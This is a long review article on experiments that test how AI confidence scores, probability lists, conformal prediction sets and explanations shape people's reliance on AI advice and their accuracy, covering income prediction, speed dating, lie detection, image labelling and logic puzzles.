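In a test of the idea, 110 people watched three-second animations of moving dots and chose the most common of four colours. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100, and could then revise their own. The five groups had AIs that differed in accuracy or in the quality of their confidence scores.

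| AI accuracy | How well scores separate right from wrong | People before advice | People after advice | Perfect use of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The last column comes from putting each group's starting accuracy into the formula. The formula assumes people are equally sure of every answer, so the true ceiling is probably a little higher. Participants still came close to it. With uninformative scores they did about as well as the AI alone, and with very informative scores they did 12 points better. The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the people it advised, but its scores showed them when it was wrong.

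This is good evidence that laypeople can use a confidence score under favourable conditions. Participants learned the correct answer after each of the 100 rounds, so they could find out how reliable the scores were. Every group saw scores, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether showing them is better than hiding them. The formula also assumes that a person is right equally often whether the model's score is high or low. That was probably close to true here, because Li and Steyvers set the AI's accuracy and the quality of its scores themselves, and there was no particular reason for its mistakes to fall on the animations that people found hard. Real models often do worse on the same cases that people find hard.

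### Predicting incomes

Zhang and colleagues tested the score in 2020 with a real model and 72 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. To make up for participants' lack of expertise, the researchers showed beside each fact how many people out of ten with that attribute earned more than that amount. Participants gained 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

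The experiment varied three things, which gave eight groups of nine people:

- The confidence score was either visible or hidden. It appeared as a message that the model was "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".
- The model's recommendation was either visible or hidden. If it was hidden, participants had to choose between their own answer and whatever the model had predicted.
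- The model either used all eight facts or lacked marital status, the most important one. In the second case, participants knew that they had information the model didn't.

After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. For each case, they gave their own answer, saw the model's information, chose between their answer and the model's, and then learned which answer was right. The researchers drew eight cases from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, so uncertain predictions were much more common than in a random sample.

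When the score was hidden, people switched to the model about equally often in all five bands. When it was visible, switching depended strongly on the score (p < 0.001 for the difference in pattern). People who saw a score above 80% switched significantly more often than those who saw no score. Between 60% and 80% there was little difference, and below 60% those who saw the score seemed to switch slightly less. Overall, switching was also more common when the score was visible (p = 0.035). Agreement followed the same pattern, though less sharply.

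The effect was about the same when people could not see the recommendation. They were willing to let the model decide based on a high confidence score alone.

Zhang and colleagues reported how often people switched at each confidence level, but did not separate correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Their scores were well calibrated, so about nine in ten recommendations above 80% should have been right, and most of the extra switching was probably to correct advice. The other one in ten would have been wrong despite their high scores, and showing the score would probably lower error recovery in those cases.

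People's final answers were no more accurate with the score than without it. People alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and no display helped people do significantly better than the model. With only 36 people seeing scores and 36 not, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, but it showed no sign of the large gain the researchers had hoped for.

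### Why better-placed trust did not raise accuracy

The confidence bands help to explain this. If the scores are calibrated, the model should be right about 55% of the time in the lowest band, 65% in the next, and so on up to 95%. The average of the five is 75%, exactly the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues observed. To benefit from deciding alone in the lowest band, people would have needed to be right more than 55% of the time there, but they were less accurate than the model in every band. The gap was smaller where the model was unsure.

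Participants were therefore in Ann's position. When the confidence score was high, following the model was the right choice, but people mostly agreed with it already, so they had few answers to change. When the score was low, they disagreed more often, but their own answers were no better than the model's. Someone who followed every recommendation would have got 75% of the answers right, and the confidence score gave people no good reason to do anything else.

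Marital status was meant to give some participants an advantage, but it made no significant difference to how often they switched. The model was nearly as accurate with only the other seven facts, scoring 83% on ordinary test cases instead of 84%. Extra information is complementary knowledge only if it helps the person on cases the model gets wrong.

More recent work also suggests that people and models tend to be confident about the same cases. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Those who received no explanation averaged 5.88 when the AI was certain and 5.68 when it wasn't. The difference is small but statistically clear across the whole experiment. The AI's certainty may have reassured people, or the same cases may have been easy for both. Either way, people's own confidence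 is not an independent check on the AI's confidence score.

The wider literature fits this account. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Seeing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people did with its help, but it did matter who was better alone. The combination usually beat people alone (by 0.46 standard deviations) when they were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone (by 0.54) when the AI was better.

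Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People identified 81% of birds on their own and 90% with the AI. They spotted only 55% of fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

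Their finding about confidence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares experiments that showed scores with other experiments that didn't, and these also differed in tasks, participants and models. If scores helped in some settings and did nothing in others, the average difference could easily be statistically insignificant.

### When a person's own certainty misleads

A calibrated score can also mislead people when they combine it with their own impression, as *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) argues mathematically. Suppose the model and the person are both more confident in an answer in one case than in another. The answer should then be more likely to be correct in the first case, a property the paper calls human-alignment. If it is less likely to be correct, someone who sensibly gives more weight to higher confidence will make mistakes, even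 though the model's score is calibrated on average.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea with a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, but the researchers slanted the selection of visible cards. In the worst-aligned group, players saw too few red cards when the pile's share of red was higher than the AI's probability, and too many when it was lower. The visible cards therefore misled players in the cases where they needed them to correct the AI.

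When their first guess was not the best one available, players in the better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often. But those players also saw more trustworthy cards, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A fourth group allows a cleaner test because it saw the same slanted cards as the worst-aligned group and differed only in its adjusted AI scores. The adjustment improved players' choices by just 2 points, and it is uncertain whether it helped those who started with a poor guess. So alignment probably matters, but there is much less evidence that designers can gain a lot by adjusting the scores. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), a later theoretical paper, shows that perfect alignment would also let people learn more efficiently how best to use the scores.

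### Scores and feature explanations

Zhang and colleagues ran a second, much smaller experiment to see whether local explanations would work better than a score. Nine new participants did the same income task, but instead of a score they saw a bar for each fact. The bar's length showed how strongly that fact had pushed the prediction towards a high or low income. They were compared with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen only the recommendation and one that had also seen the score.

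People who saw explanations switched about as often as those who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.66), and equally often at high and low confidence. People who saw confidence scores switched more often than either group. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, though it was slightly lower with explanations.

Readers could also have told from the bars when the model was unsure, because the bars for a high and a low income then nearly cancelled out. But they had to add up the bars to see this, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training instead checked whether the longest bar made sense. That bar often belonged to marital status, which was a plausible reason whether or not the model was sure. A percentage gives the result of the addition directly. With nine people per group, though, this is only a tentative case for preferring scores to bars.

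### Predicting second dates

Two years later, a much larger experiment seemed to contradict the first. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) asked 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Participants read a profile, gave a first answer, saw the model's recommendation and score, and gave a final answer. They also estimated the probability that the model was right, from 0 to 1.

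All participants saw confidence scores, which were always between 0.5 and 0.8 for half of them and between 0.8 and 1 for the other half. The researchers also told participants that the model had been right on either 60% or 90% of earlier cases (its stated accuracy). After judging 20 cases, participants learned how often the model had been right on those cases (its observed accuracy), which was either 55% or 95%. They then judged 20 more.

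The table shows how much of the variation between participants each factor accounted for. A value of 0.111 means about 11%, and a star marks p < 0.05.

| | Belief that the model is right | Agreement | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First 20 cases, model right on 55%** | | | |
| High or low scores | 0.111* | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.016* | 0.007* | 0.008* |
| **First 20 cases, model right on 95%** | | | |
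| High or low scores | 0.054* | 0.006* | 0.001 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.020* | 0.005 | 0.022* |
| **Last 20 cases** | | | |
| High or low scores | 0.071* | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.018* | 0.006* | 0.009* |
| Observed accuracy | 0.044* | 0.029* | 0.126* |

These figures come from the supplement to Rechkemmer and Yin's *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*. High confidence scores clearly raised people's belief in the model, by 7.2 percentage points in the first group, but had almost no effect on what people did. The one starred result for agreement is barely significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers' second method of analysis does not confirm it. Stated accuracy had a small but more consistent effect. In the first group, people told that the model was 90% accurate switched to its answer 5.5 percentage points more often than people told it was 60% accurate, although the recommendations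 and confidence scores were identical. Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on switching.

Belief may have changed so much more than behaviour partly because of how belief was measured. Participants saw a score between 0 and 1 and soon afterwards had to give their own number between 0 and 1, so they may have used the score as a starting point. Rechkemmer and Yin also suggest that people switch only when their belief passes some threshold. In that case, a rise from, say, 60% to 67% would often not change their decision.

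Another reason is that participants had little ability at the task themselves. Before seeing the recommendation, they were right on only 53.6% of the first 20 cases. If they had known this and believed the scores, participants in both groups should have followed nearly every recommendation, because even the low scores were mostly above 54%.

### Do the two experiments conflict?

The findings of these two studies mostly don't conflict, because the studies make different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared people who saw confidence scores with people who didn't, across cases where the model's confidence ranged from 50% to 100%, and found that seeing a score changes which recommendations a person follows. Rechkemmer and Yin compared people advised by a generally confident model with people advised by a generally unsure one, and found that people don't follow the confident model's advice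 more often overall.

Both can be true if people judge a score by comparing it with others they have seen. A recommendation at 92% stands out after several at 58%, but not to someone who has only seen scores above 80%. Rechkemmer and Yin also averaged each person's answers over 20 cases, so the published averages would not show whether participants followed the model more at 0.78 than at 0.55.

In the income experiment, the score increased switching only above 80%, the same cutoff that separates the two groups in the speed-dating experiment. If people responded to the percentage itself, the high-score group in the speed-dating experiment should have switched noticeably more often, and that experiment was large enough to detect even a fairly small difference. Together, the experiments suggest that contrast between cases matters more than the absolute number, although nobody has varied the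 two separately with the same task.

Another explanation, from Rechkemmer and Yin, is that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate, so a score matters more when it is the only indicator of performance. This probably explains part of the difference, but it doesn't fit the income experiment well. Participants in that experiment responded to the score even though Zhang and colleagues told them how accurate the model had been on the last ten practice cases, and then told them after every case whether it was right.

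### When the person is unsure and the model is sure

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh looked more closely at the comparison between the model's confidence and the person's own. In *Why not both?* (2025), they used the same census data, with the threshold raised to $100,000 to allow for inflation. The abstract gives the number of participants as 120, but the methods section, which breaks them down by age and gender, has 112. Each person saw one of four displays:

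- the recommendation alone;
- the recommendation with its confidence score;
- both of these, plus the model's record for each of the two answers;
- all of the above, plus charts showing the importance of each feature.

The researchers had selected the cases so that people would be sure about half of them and unsure about the rest, and so that the model's confidence score would be high (above 80%) for half and low (below 65%) for the rest. Each person judged four cases for each combination of human and model confidence.

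Advice helped most when the person was unsure and the model's confidence was high, as expected if the scores work as intended. When the person was sure and the model's confidence was low, accuracy barely changed, because people kept their own answers. When both were highly confident, accuracy fell slightly, and the fall was significant only for people who saw the feature charts.

However, the gain for unsure people with a sure model was also significant among those who saw only the recommendation and couldn't know the model was sure. They may have followed the model because they had no strong opinion, and benefited because it was usually right on those cases. So the score can't explain all of the gain, and it may explain little of it.

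The other accuracy results are just as ambiguous. People who saw the score ended up significantly more accurate than the model's 75%, while people who saw only the recommendation did not. But both groups improved significantly on their own first answers, so this doesn't show that the score helped. If anything, the switching results suggest that it didn't. People who saw only the recommendation switched in 50% of disagreements, and 70% of their switches led to the right answer. People who also saw the score switched in 37% of disagreements, and 67% of their switches were right. If the score had helped people choose when to switch, the share of correct switches should have been higher with it. These numbers come from a small experiment, and the researchers did not test them for significance.

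In one of the three groups that saw the score, people rated their reliance on the model about 19% higher when its confidence was high than when it was low. This supports the finding of Zhang and colleagues that people respond to scores when the scores vary from case to case. In the other two groups that saw the score, and in the group that didn't, reported reliance hardly changed with the model's confidence.

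In the preprint *Why not both?* (2023), as in the speed-dating experiment, people seem to have given more weight to a statement about the model's past accuracy than to its confidence score. Some participants saw the score and were also told that the model was right 91% of the time when it predicted less than $100,000 and 59% when it predicted more. When they disagreed with the model, and they were unsure but its confidence was high, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if that answer was "less" and 41% if it was "more". Among participants who saw only the score, the rates were 60% and 57%.

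This did not obviously improve their decisions, since only 58% of their switches were right. The figures may also have misled them. The researchers describe the figures as recall, the share of people earning more than $100,000 whom the model identifies, but the sentence on the screen describes how often the model is right when it predicts more than $100,000. The two can be very different, so a person who took the sentence literally might have trusted one answer too much and the other too little.

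### When the recommendation is an accusation

The recommendations so far have been about harmless matters, such as a stranger's income, but people may respond differently to a score when following the advice means accusing someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and missed deadlines were truthful. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious lie detector on a scale from −50 (certainly deceptive) to +50 (certainly truthful), and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for half of the participants and 54% of the time for the other half.

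The researchers found no tendency for participants to stay closer to the accurate detector when it was confident, although they had expected one. Participants moved an average of 19 points towards "truthful" when the detector called an account deceptive, but only 5 points towards "deceptive" when it called an account truthful. Their verdicts were also further from the detector's the more confident it was that an account was deceptive.

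Part of this could come from the scale. Someone who never goes beyond mild suspicion, say −10, will be 10 points away from a verdict of −20 and 35 points away from a verdict of −45, even without reacting to the confidence. But the scale is symmetrical, and the distance did not grow in the same way when the detector was confident that an account was truthful. So the distance depended on whether the verdict was for or against the writer, as well as on the number.

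This reluctance made people less accurate. Loconte and colleagues measured how well verdicts separated truthful accounts from deceptive ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The accurate detector scored 0.90 alone, but people who used it scored only 0.76. People who used the poor detector scored 0.57, about the same as the detector's own 0.54.

However, this loss doesn't show what happens when people ignore an informative score, because the researchers assigned confidence levels at random. The accurate detector was right about 89% of the time at every confidence level, so participants would have done best to accept all its verdicts. The study also had no group without scores, so we don't know whether people would have followed the "deceptive" verdicts more often if no score had appeared beside them.

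Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless they have a strong reason for doubt, and that they worry about the social consequences of a false accusation. If wrongly calling someone a liar is three times as bad as missing a lie, a person should accuse only when the chance of a lie is above 75%. This is a good reason to reject weak accusations, but it doesn't explain why people would resist the most confident ones. Overconfidence may also contribute. Participants who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies moved further from its verdicts, although research has consistently found that laypeople detect lies little better than chance.

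## Probabilities for every possible answer

A display can show the probability of every class, such as "leopard 62%, jaguar 30%, cheetah 8%", instead of only the confidence score. People who doubt the recommendation then have other answers to check. In experiments, lists tended to help people recover from errors when the right answer was on the list, and sometimes did harm when it wasn't. Averaged over all cases, people who saw a list were mostly about as accurate as people who saw only the top answer.

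### What a list adds to one score

If there are only two possible answers and their probabilities add up to 1, the list adds nothing. A leopard at 62% leaves 38% for the jaguar. With more answers, the same confidence score can belong to very different lists, as in this invented example:

| | Leopard | Jaguar | Cheetah | Ocelot | Lynx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 45% | 43% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
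| Clear leader | 45% | 15% | 14% | 13% | 13% |

The system recommends "leopard" with a confidence score of 45% in both cases, and if the probabilities are calibrated, it is right equally often in both. But suppose someone looks closely and rules out the leopard. In the close race, the jaguar is then the answer 43 times in 55, or 78% of the time. With the clear leader, the best remaining guess is right only 15 times in 55, or 27%. (This assumes that ruling out the leopard doesn't change the balance between the other animals.)

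When the top two probabilities are close, people can see that those two answers are worth comparing. If the answers are jaguar and leopard, for example, they can look for features that distinguish the two animals. On a task with many options, this could make people much better at correcting the AI's errors.

A list also helps when some mistakes are worse than others. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, discuss a doctor who assesses skin conditions from photographs patients send in. Even if the likeliest diagnosis is harmless, a moderate chance of melanoma is a good reason to follow up. A confidence score for the harmless diagnosis wouldn't show how much of the remaining probability belonged to melanoma.

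These advantages depend on every probability in the list being reliable, not just the first. Hullman and colleagues point out that the amount of data needed to calibrate a model across all its classes grows exponentially with the number of classes. A model could therefore have a reliable confidence score but much less reliable probabilities further down the list.

### What it costs in effort and attention

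When the recommendation is right, the wrong answers listed with it take time to read and give people a chance to talk themselves out of following it.

*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) found a related trade-off with a different kind of alternative. Participants received a result from an AI agent's data analysis, and some also saw the results other reasonable analyses would have produced. Those who saw the alternatives gave less weight to extreme results but reported more mental effort.

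Showing alternatives can also fail to help people when the AI is wrong. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants whose explanations compared the AI's suggestion with an alternative followed wrong suggestions about as often as those whose explanations covered only the suggestion. According to the paper, this was likely because the alternative was an even worse choice whenever the suggestion was wrong.

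### Noisy photographs and shades of green

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) tested a list that used colours instead of percentages. Its 135 participants sorted photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as bear, bicycle, oven and truck. Added visual noise made some photographs hard to recognise and left others clear. Each person judged 192 photographs, first alone and then with advice, and learned the right answer after each one.

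About half of the participants saw all 16 classes in a grid, where a darker green meant a higher probability. One class was dark green and the rest were white when nearly all the probability was on that class, and several were pale green when the probability was spread among them. The other participants saw only the most probable class, always in the same green. Each person worked with one of three classifiers, which were less accurate than people (A), about as accurate (B) or more accurate (C). The table shows the effect of displaying the probabilities.

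| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| A (worse than people) | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| B (about equal) | no significant difference | 41% higher |
| C (better than people) | 14% higher | 30% lower |

Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a percentage change in odds means a smaller change in accuracy. If people were right 75% of the time without the shades, their odds would be 3 to 1. Raising those odds by 14% gives an accuracy of about 77%, and lowering them by 23% gives about 70%. The shades made classifier A's advice less helpful than a single answer, but people's final answers were still better on average than their first answers, given without advice.

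With classifier A, people who saw the shades changed their answers more often and were less accurate, so many of the extra changes were probably mistakes. With classifier C, they changed their answers less often and were more accurate. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who were sure of their first answer kept it when the classifier's shades were pale, but that without shades they could only go by how good the classifier was in general and followed it too readily.

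Some of the extra switching may have occurred simply because the shaded grid often gave people several answers to change to, whereas the plain display gave them one. The measure appears to count any change of answer.

Either low accuracy or poor calibration could explain why Classifier A's probabilities did harm, because it was the worst of the three classifiers on both. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect calibration, because misleading shades would lead people towards wrong answers, but they acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. The shaded grid also added both the classifier's confidence in its top answer and the probabilities of the other 15 classes, so the confidence score alone might have had the same effect.

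Each group had only 20 to 24 people. The published analysis adjusts for the amount of noise in a photograph, but apparently not for how good each person was before seeing advice. A few unusually skilled participants could therefore account for part of these differences.

The same researchers used the shaded grid a year earlier, with more encouraging results, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022). In that study, 132 people judged 192 photographs with the grid in view from the start and another 64 without advice. The grid raised accuracy with all three classifiers, including one that was less accurate than people. Participants came close to a demanding upper limit, which counts a photograph as solved if either the person or the classifier gets it right.

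The two experiments are compatible. No participant in the 2022 experiment saw a single answer without shades, so it shows that the advice helped but not that the probabilities did. The weakest classifier in 2022 also had at least some training on noisy photographs, while the weakest in 2023 had none, which may have made its probabilities less trustworthy. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also give reasons why their 2022 task suited people well: everyone is an expert at recognising bears and bicycles, participants had to rate their own confidence, and they found out after each photograph whether they and the classifier had been right.

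### One answer, ten answers or a prediction set

Sixteen classes fit into a small grid, but many classifiers have far more. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to choose among 1,000 possible labels. Each person labelled 16 photographs and earned 25 cents for every correct label. There were four groups:

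- no advice;
- the model's top answer with its probability;
- the ten likeliest answers with their probabilities;
- a conformal prediction set.

A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers that usually gets longer when the model is less certain. Researchers use labelled examples to set the cutoff for including an answer, so that on average a chosen share of the sets, such as 95%, contain the right answer. In this experiment, the sets listed labels in order of probability but showed no numbers. All participants could also search for labels that were not shown.

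Each person saw four ordinary photographs and 12 that were unfamiliar to the model because the researchers had distorted them with heavy blur, frost or snow effects. The researchers classed photographs as easy or hard by how much probability the model assigned to the right label, then divided them again by the length of their prediction sets. The table shows how accurate people were on four types of photograph.

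| Photographs | Right label ranked first | Right label in top ten | Accuracy with top answer | Accuracy with top ten | Accuracy with prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 40% | 100% | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 0% | 60% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 10% | 20% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

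On the easy distorted photographs, the top answer was always right, so accuracy there measures how often people agreed with correct advice. Accuracy was slightly lower with ten answers than with one, though the difference is within the margin of error. This fits the idea that extra answers distract people from a good recommendation. On easy ordinary photographs, people with prediction sets again did no better than people with one or ten answers.

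On the hard distorted photographs with shorter sets, the classifier's top answer was always wrong, so every correct response was a recovery from its error. People shown ten answers recovered more than twice as often as people shown one. People without advice got 23.6% right, which was better than people shown one answer but worse than people shown ten.

With longer sets, the list of ten included the right label for only two of the ten photographs. People did worse with ten answers than with one, and people without advice did better than either group, at 52.2%. This is probably because people with a list search it when they should be searching their memory or the other 990 labels. About 60% of the people with one answer explored the full tree of labels to find a better match, compared with 23% of those with ten.

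So a long list helps most when the model narrowly misses the right answer and least when it is far off. This conclusion comes from very few images, since each hard row in the table covers only ten photographs. Across the whole experiment, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. People were right 63% of the time with one answer and 64% with ten, compared with 66% with prediction sets and 41% without advice.

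People often miss the right label even when it is on the screen. When people mislabelled an ordinary photograph, the right label was among the answers they were shown 80% of the time for those given ten answers and 60% of the time for those given prediction sets. Both groups also took slightly longer than people who saw one answer or none. A wrong suggestion can still help, however. On the hard ordinary photographs with shorter sets, people who saw one answer were about as accurate as people without advice, but their mistakes were closer to the right label in the tree of labels.

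Participants could describe their strategies at the end, and few mentioned the probabilities. Of the 150 people shown ten answers, 35 wrote that they trusted the predictions, and about 19 of those said they relied more on answers with a high probability, such as 50% or more. Among people shown one answer, about 7 of the 23 who trusted the predictions said the same. Others may have used the probabilities without mentioning them. But a quarter of the people shown ten answers said they looked at the predictions only when a photograph was too hard, which suggests that many people use a list more for ideas than for its probabilities.

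### How long should the list be?

The length of a prediction set conveys some of the same information as the probabilities, since a set might have one label when the model is fairly sure and 30 when it isn't. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people benefit from this. The 450 main participants each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They worked without help, with the model's three most likely answers, or with a prediction set. The researchers chose the sets so that they contained the right answer about as often as the lists of three.

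On all three tasks, people were more accurate with prediction sets than with three answers. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers and helped most when they contained only one. Nobody saw probabilities or a ranking, so the benefit came from leaving out unlikely answers, from the information in the set's length, or from both. In a follow-up on the emotion task, accuracy was 56.9% with sets that averaged 2.8 answers and 59.1% with sets that averaged 2.5. The difference is small, but it fits the view that each extra wrong answer lowers accuracy. The sets did not consistently save time.

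The experiment had no group that saw only the model's top answer, and the sets might have compared less favourably with that. The top answer was right for 67.2% of the emotions, so people would have done better by always accepting it than they did with the sets. The same was true for the names, but not for the photographs.

Hullman and colleagues describe two ways of using a set. Some people form their own opinion and check whether it is in the set, while others consider only the answers in the set. Neither group learns which of those answers is most likely. Calibrated probabilities would show this, but it is unclear from the experiments whether people would use them. A display that combines a short list of variable length with probabilities might have the benefits of both, but neither experiment tested one.

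### Visual puzzles

The tasks so far have mostly involved recognising things. In experiments from 2026, Cohen and colleagues compared probabilities with other kinds of support on two reasoning tasks, one visual and one verbal. This is the most direct test of whether the best display depends on the task.

In the visual task, 100 university students from scientific and technical fields picked the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. They earned 10 shekels for each correct answer. They were split into five groups of 20. One group had no AI support, and the other four saw the AI's answer either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the image regions that most affected it, or the probabilities of all eight options. The researchers selected puzzles to fix the AI's accuracy at 60%, so each person with AI support saw six right recommendations and four wrong ones.

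Most of the improvement came from the AI's answer itself. People were right 24.6% of the time without support and between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time in the four groups with AI support. People who saw the probabilities had the highest accuracy (60.5%) and the highest error recovery (37.5%). People with written explanations followed more of the correct advice (84.2% against 75.8%) but recovered from only 16.2% of the errors.

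None of the differences between the four displays was statistically significant. The difference in error recovery came closest (p = 0.055). Participants who saw probabilities rated their display clearer than the explanation groups rated theirs.

There are other reasons to be careful with the probability group's lead. The advice came from different models. A neural network built for such puzzles supplied the answers shown with probabilities and heatmaps, the chatbot Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied those shown with written explanations, and people who saw only an answer got an equal mix. The researchers also chose the puzzles separately for each group so that each model would have six right and four wrong answers, which means some groups may have had easier puzzles. People with probabilities solved 37.5% of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong, which is suspicious because people without any support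 solved only 24.6% overall. Perhaps the list helped them by ranking the right answer second, or perhaps those four puzzles were easier for people.

### Did people use the gap?

Cohen and colleagues also tried a simple rule on the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities. The rule accepts the AI's answer if its probability is more than 10 percentage points above that of the second most likely answer, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. The researchers chose the 10-point threshold before looking at how people had performed. With this rule, accuracy would have been 69.5%, nine percentage points higher than people achieved themselves.

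The published percentages show where the nine points come from. The 20 people gave 200 answers in total, 120 with right recommendations and 80 with wrong ones. The number of times they rejected good advice or corrected bad advice works out as follows:

| Gap between first and second place | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations corrected |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 points | 23 | 5 |
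| 10 points or less | 6 | 25 |

People's disagreements with the AI were usually worthwhile when the gap was small, but when it was large, they rejected almost five right recommendations for every wrong one they corrected. The list was therefore useful for deciding when to overrule the AI, and people could have gained a lot by giving it more attention.

The probabilities were unadjusted softmax outputs, often spread over many of the eight options, so they may have been poor estimates of the chance of being right. The rule could still work, because it only requires the gap to be larger when the AI is right than when it is wrong. But the calculation depends on ten puzzles from one model, and a 10-point cutoff might do much worse on other puzzles. The calculation also does not show that people would follow such a rule if someone explained it to them.

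### Logic questions

The verbal task used questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, which ask people to analyse a short argument and choose one of four answers. Another 80 students answered ten questions each. As before, they were in groups of 20 and received six right recommendations and four wrong ones. ChatGPT-5 supplied all the recommendations, so the groups differed only in what appeared beside the recommendations.

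| Display | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to exceed the AI's own 60% accuracy. They followed more of the good advice and also corrected more of the bad advice, which is rare in this literature, but they still missed more than half of the AI's errors. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for error recovery and for accuracy. One of the two is probably a copying mistake, which makes the evidence that error recovery differed between the displays less secure.

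The probabilities seem to have made people more sceptical of all the advice. Compared with the recommendation alone, agreement with correct advice fell by 7.5 points and error recovery rose by 7.5 points. By the accuracy identity, the effect on final accuracy in percentage points is

change = p × (−7.5) + (1 − p) × 7.5 = 7.5 × (1 − 2p)

where p is the share of recommendations that are right. The two effects cancel when the AI is right half the time. At 60%, as in the experiment, the probabilities cost 1.5 points, which is the difference between 48.5% and 47.0%. At 90% they would cost 6 points if people behaved the same way. The researchers had deliberately picked hard questions, so in ordinary use the AI would probably be right more often and the loss would be larger.

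These differences are descriptive and tiny in absolute terms. Across 20 people, agreements fell from 75 (62.5%) to 66 (55.0%), and corrections rose from 22 (27.5%) to 28 (35.0%). One or two unusually stubborn participants could produce differences of this size. The experiment gives no good reason to think that probabilities helped on the logic questions, but it is too small to show that they did harm.

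### Are words different from pictures?

Numbers may suit visual tasks, and words may suit verbal ones. Cohen and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A written explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in sentences, which the reader then has to turn back into shapes. An explanation of a logic question is in the same form as the problem, so people can check each step against the text.

But the two tasks differed in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge. The probabilities in the puzzles came from a classifier's softmax outputs. For the logic questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 how confident it was in each answer, and it often gave wrong answers very high probabilities. People who saw a wrong answer at 95% had little reason to check the others. The probabilities may therefore have failed because they were inaccurate rather than because the task was verbal.

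The explanations differed too. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the best choice in three or four lines. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer choice. If participants saw all of that text, they could compare the reasoning for each answer, while those who got puzzle explanations read an argument for only one. This might explain much of the difference in error recovery, which was 47.5% with explanations for the logic questions and 16.2% with explanations for the puzzles. ChatGPT-5 is also newer and stronger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

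Other experiments with text suggest that explanations don't always help as much. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI's predictions more often when they came with a neutral written explanation than when they were shown alone. This is useful only when the predictions are right. For fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* found that the best support was to show raters the evidence and search results without the AI's verdict. This helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. Displays that included more of the AI's reasoning or its judgement helped more on some questions but increased overreliance on others.

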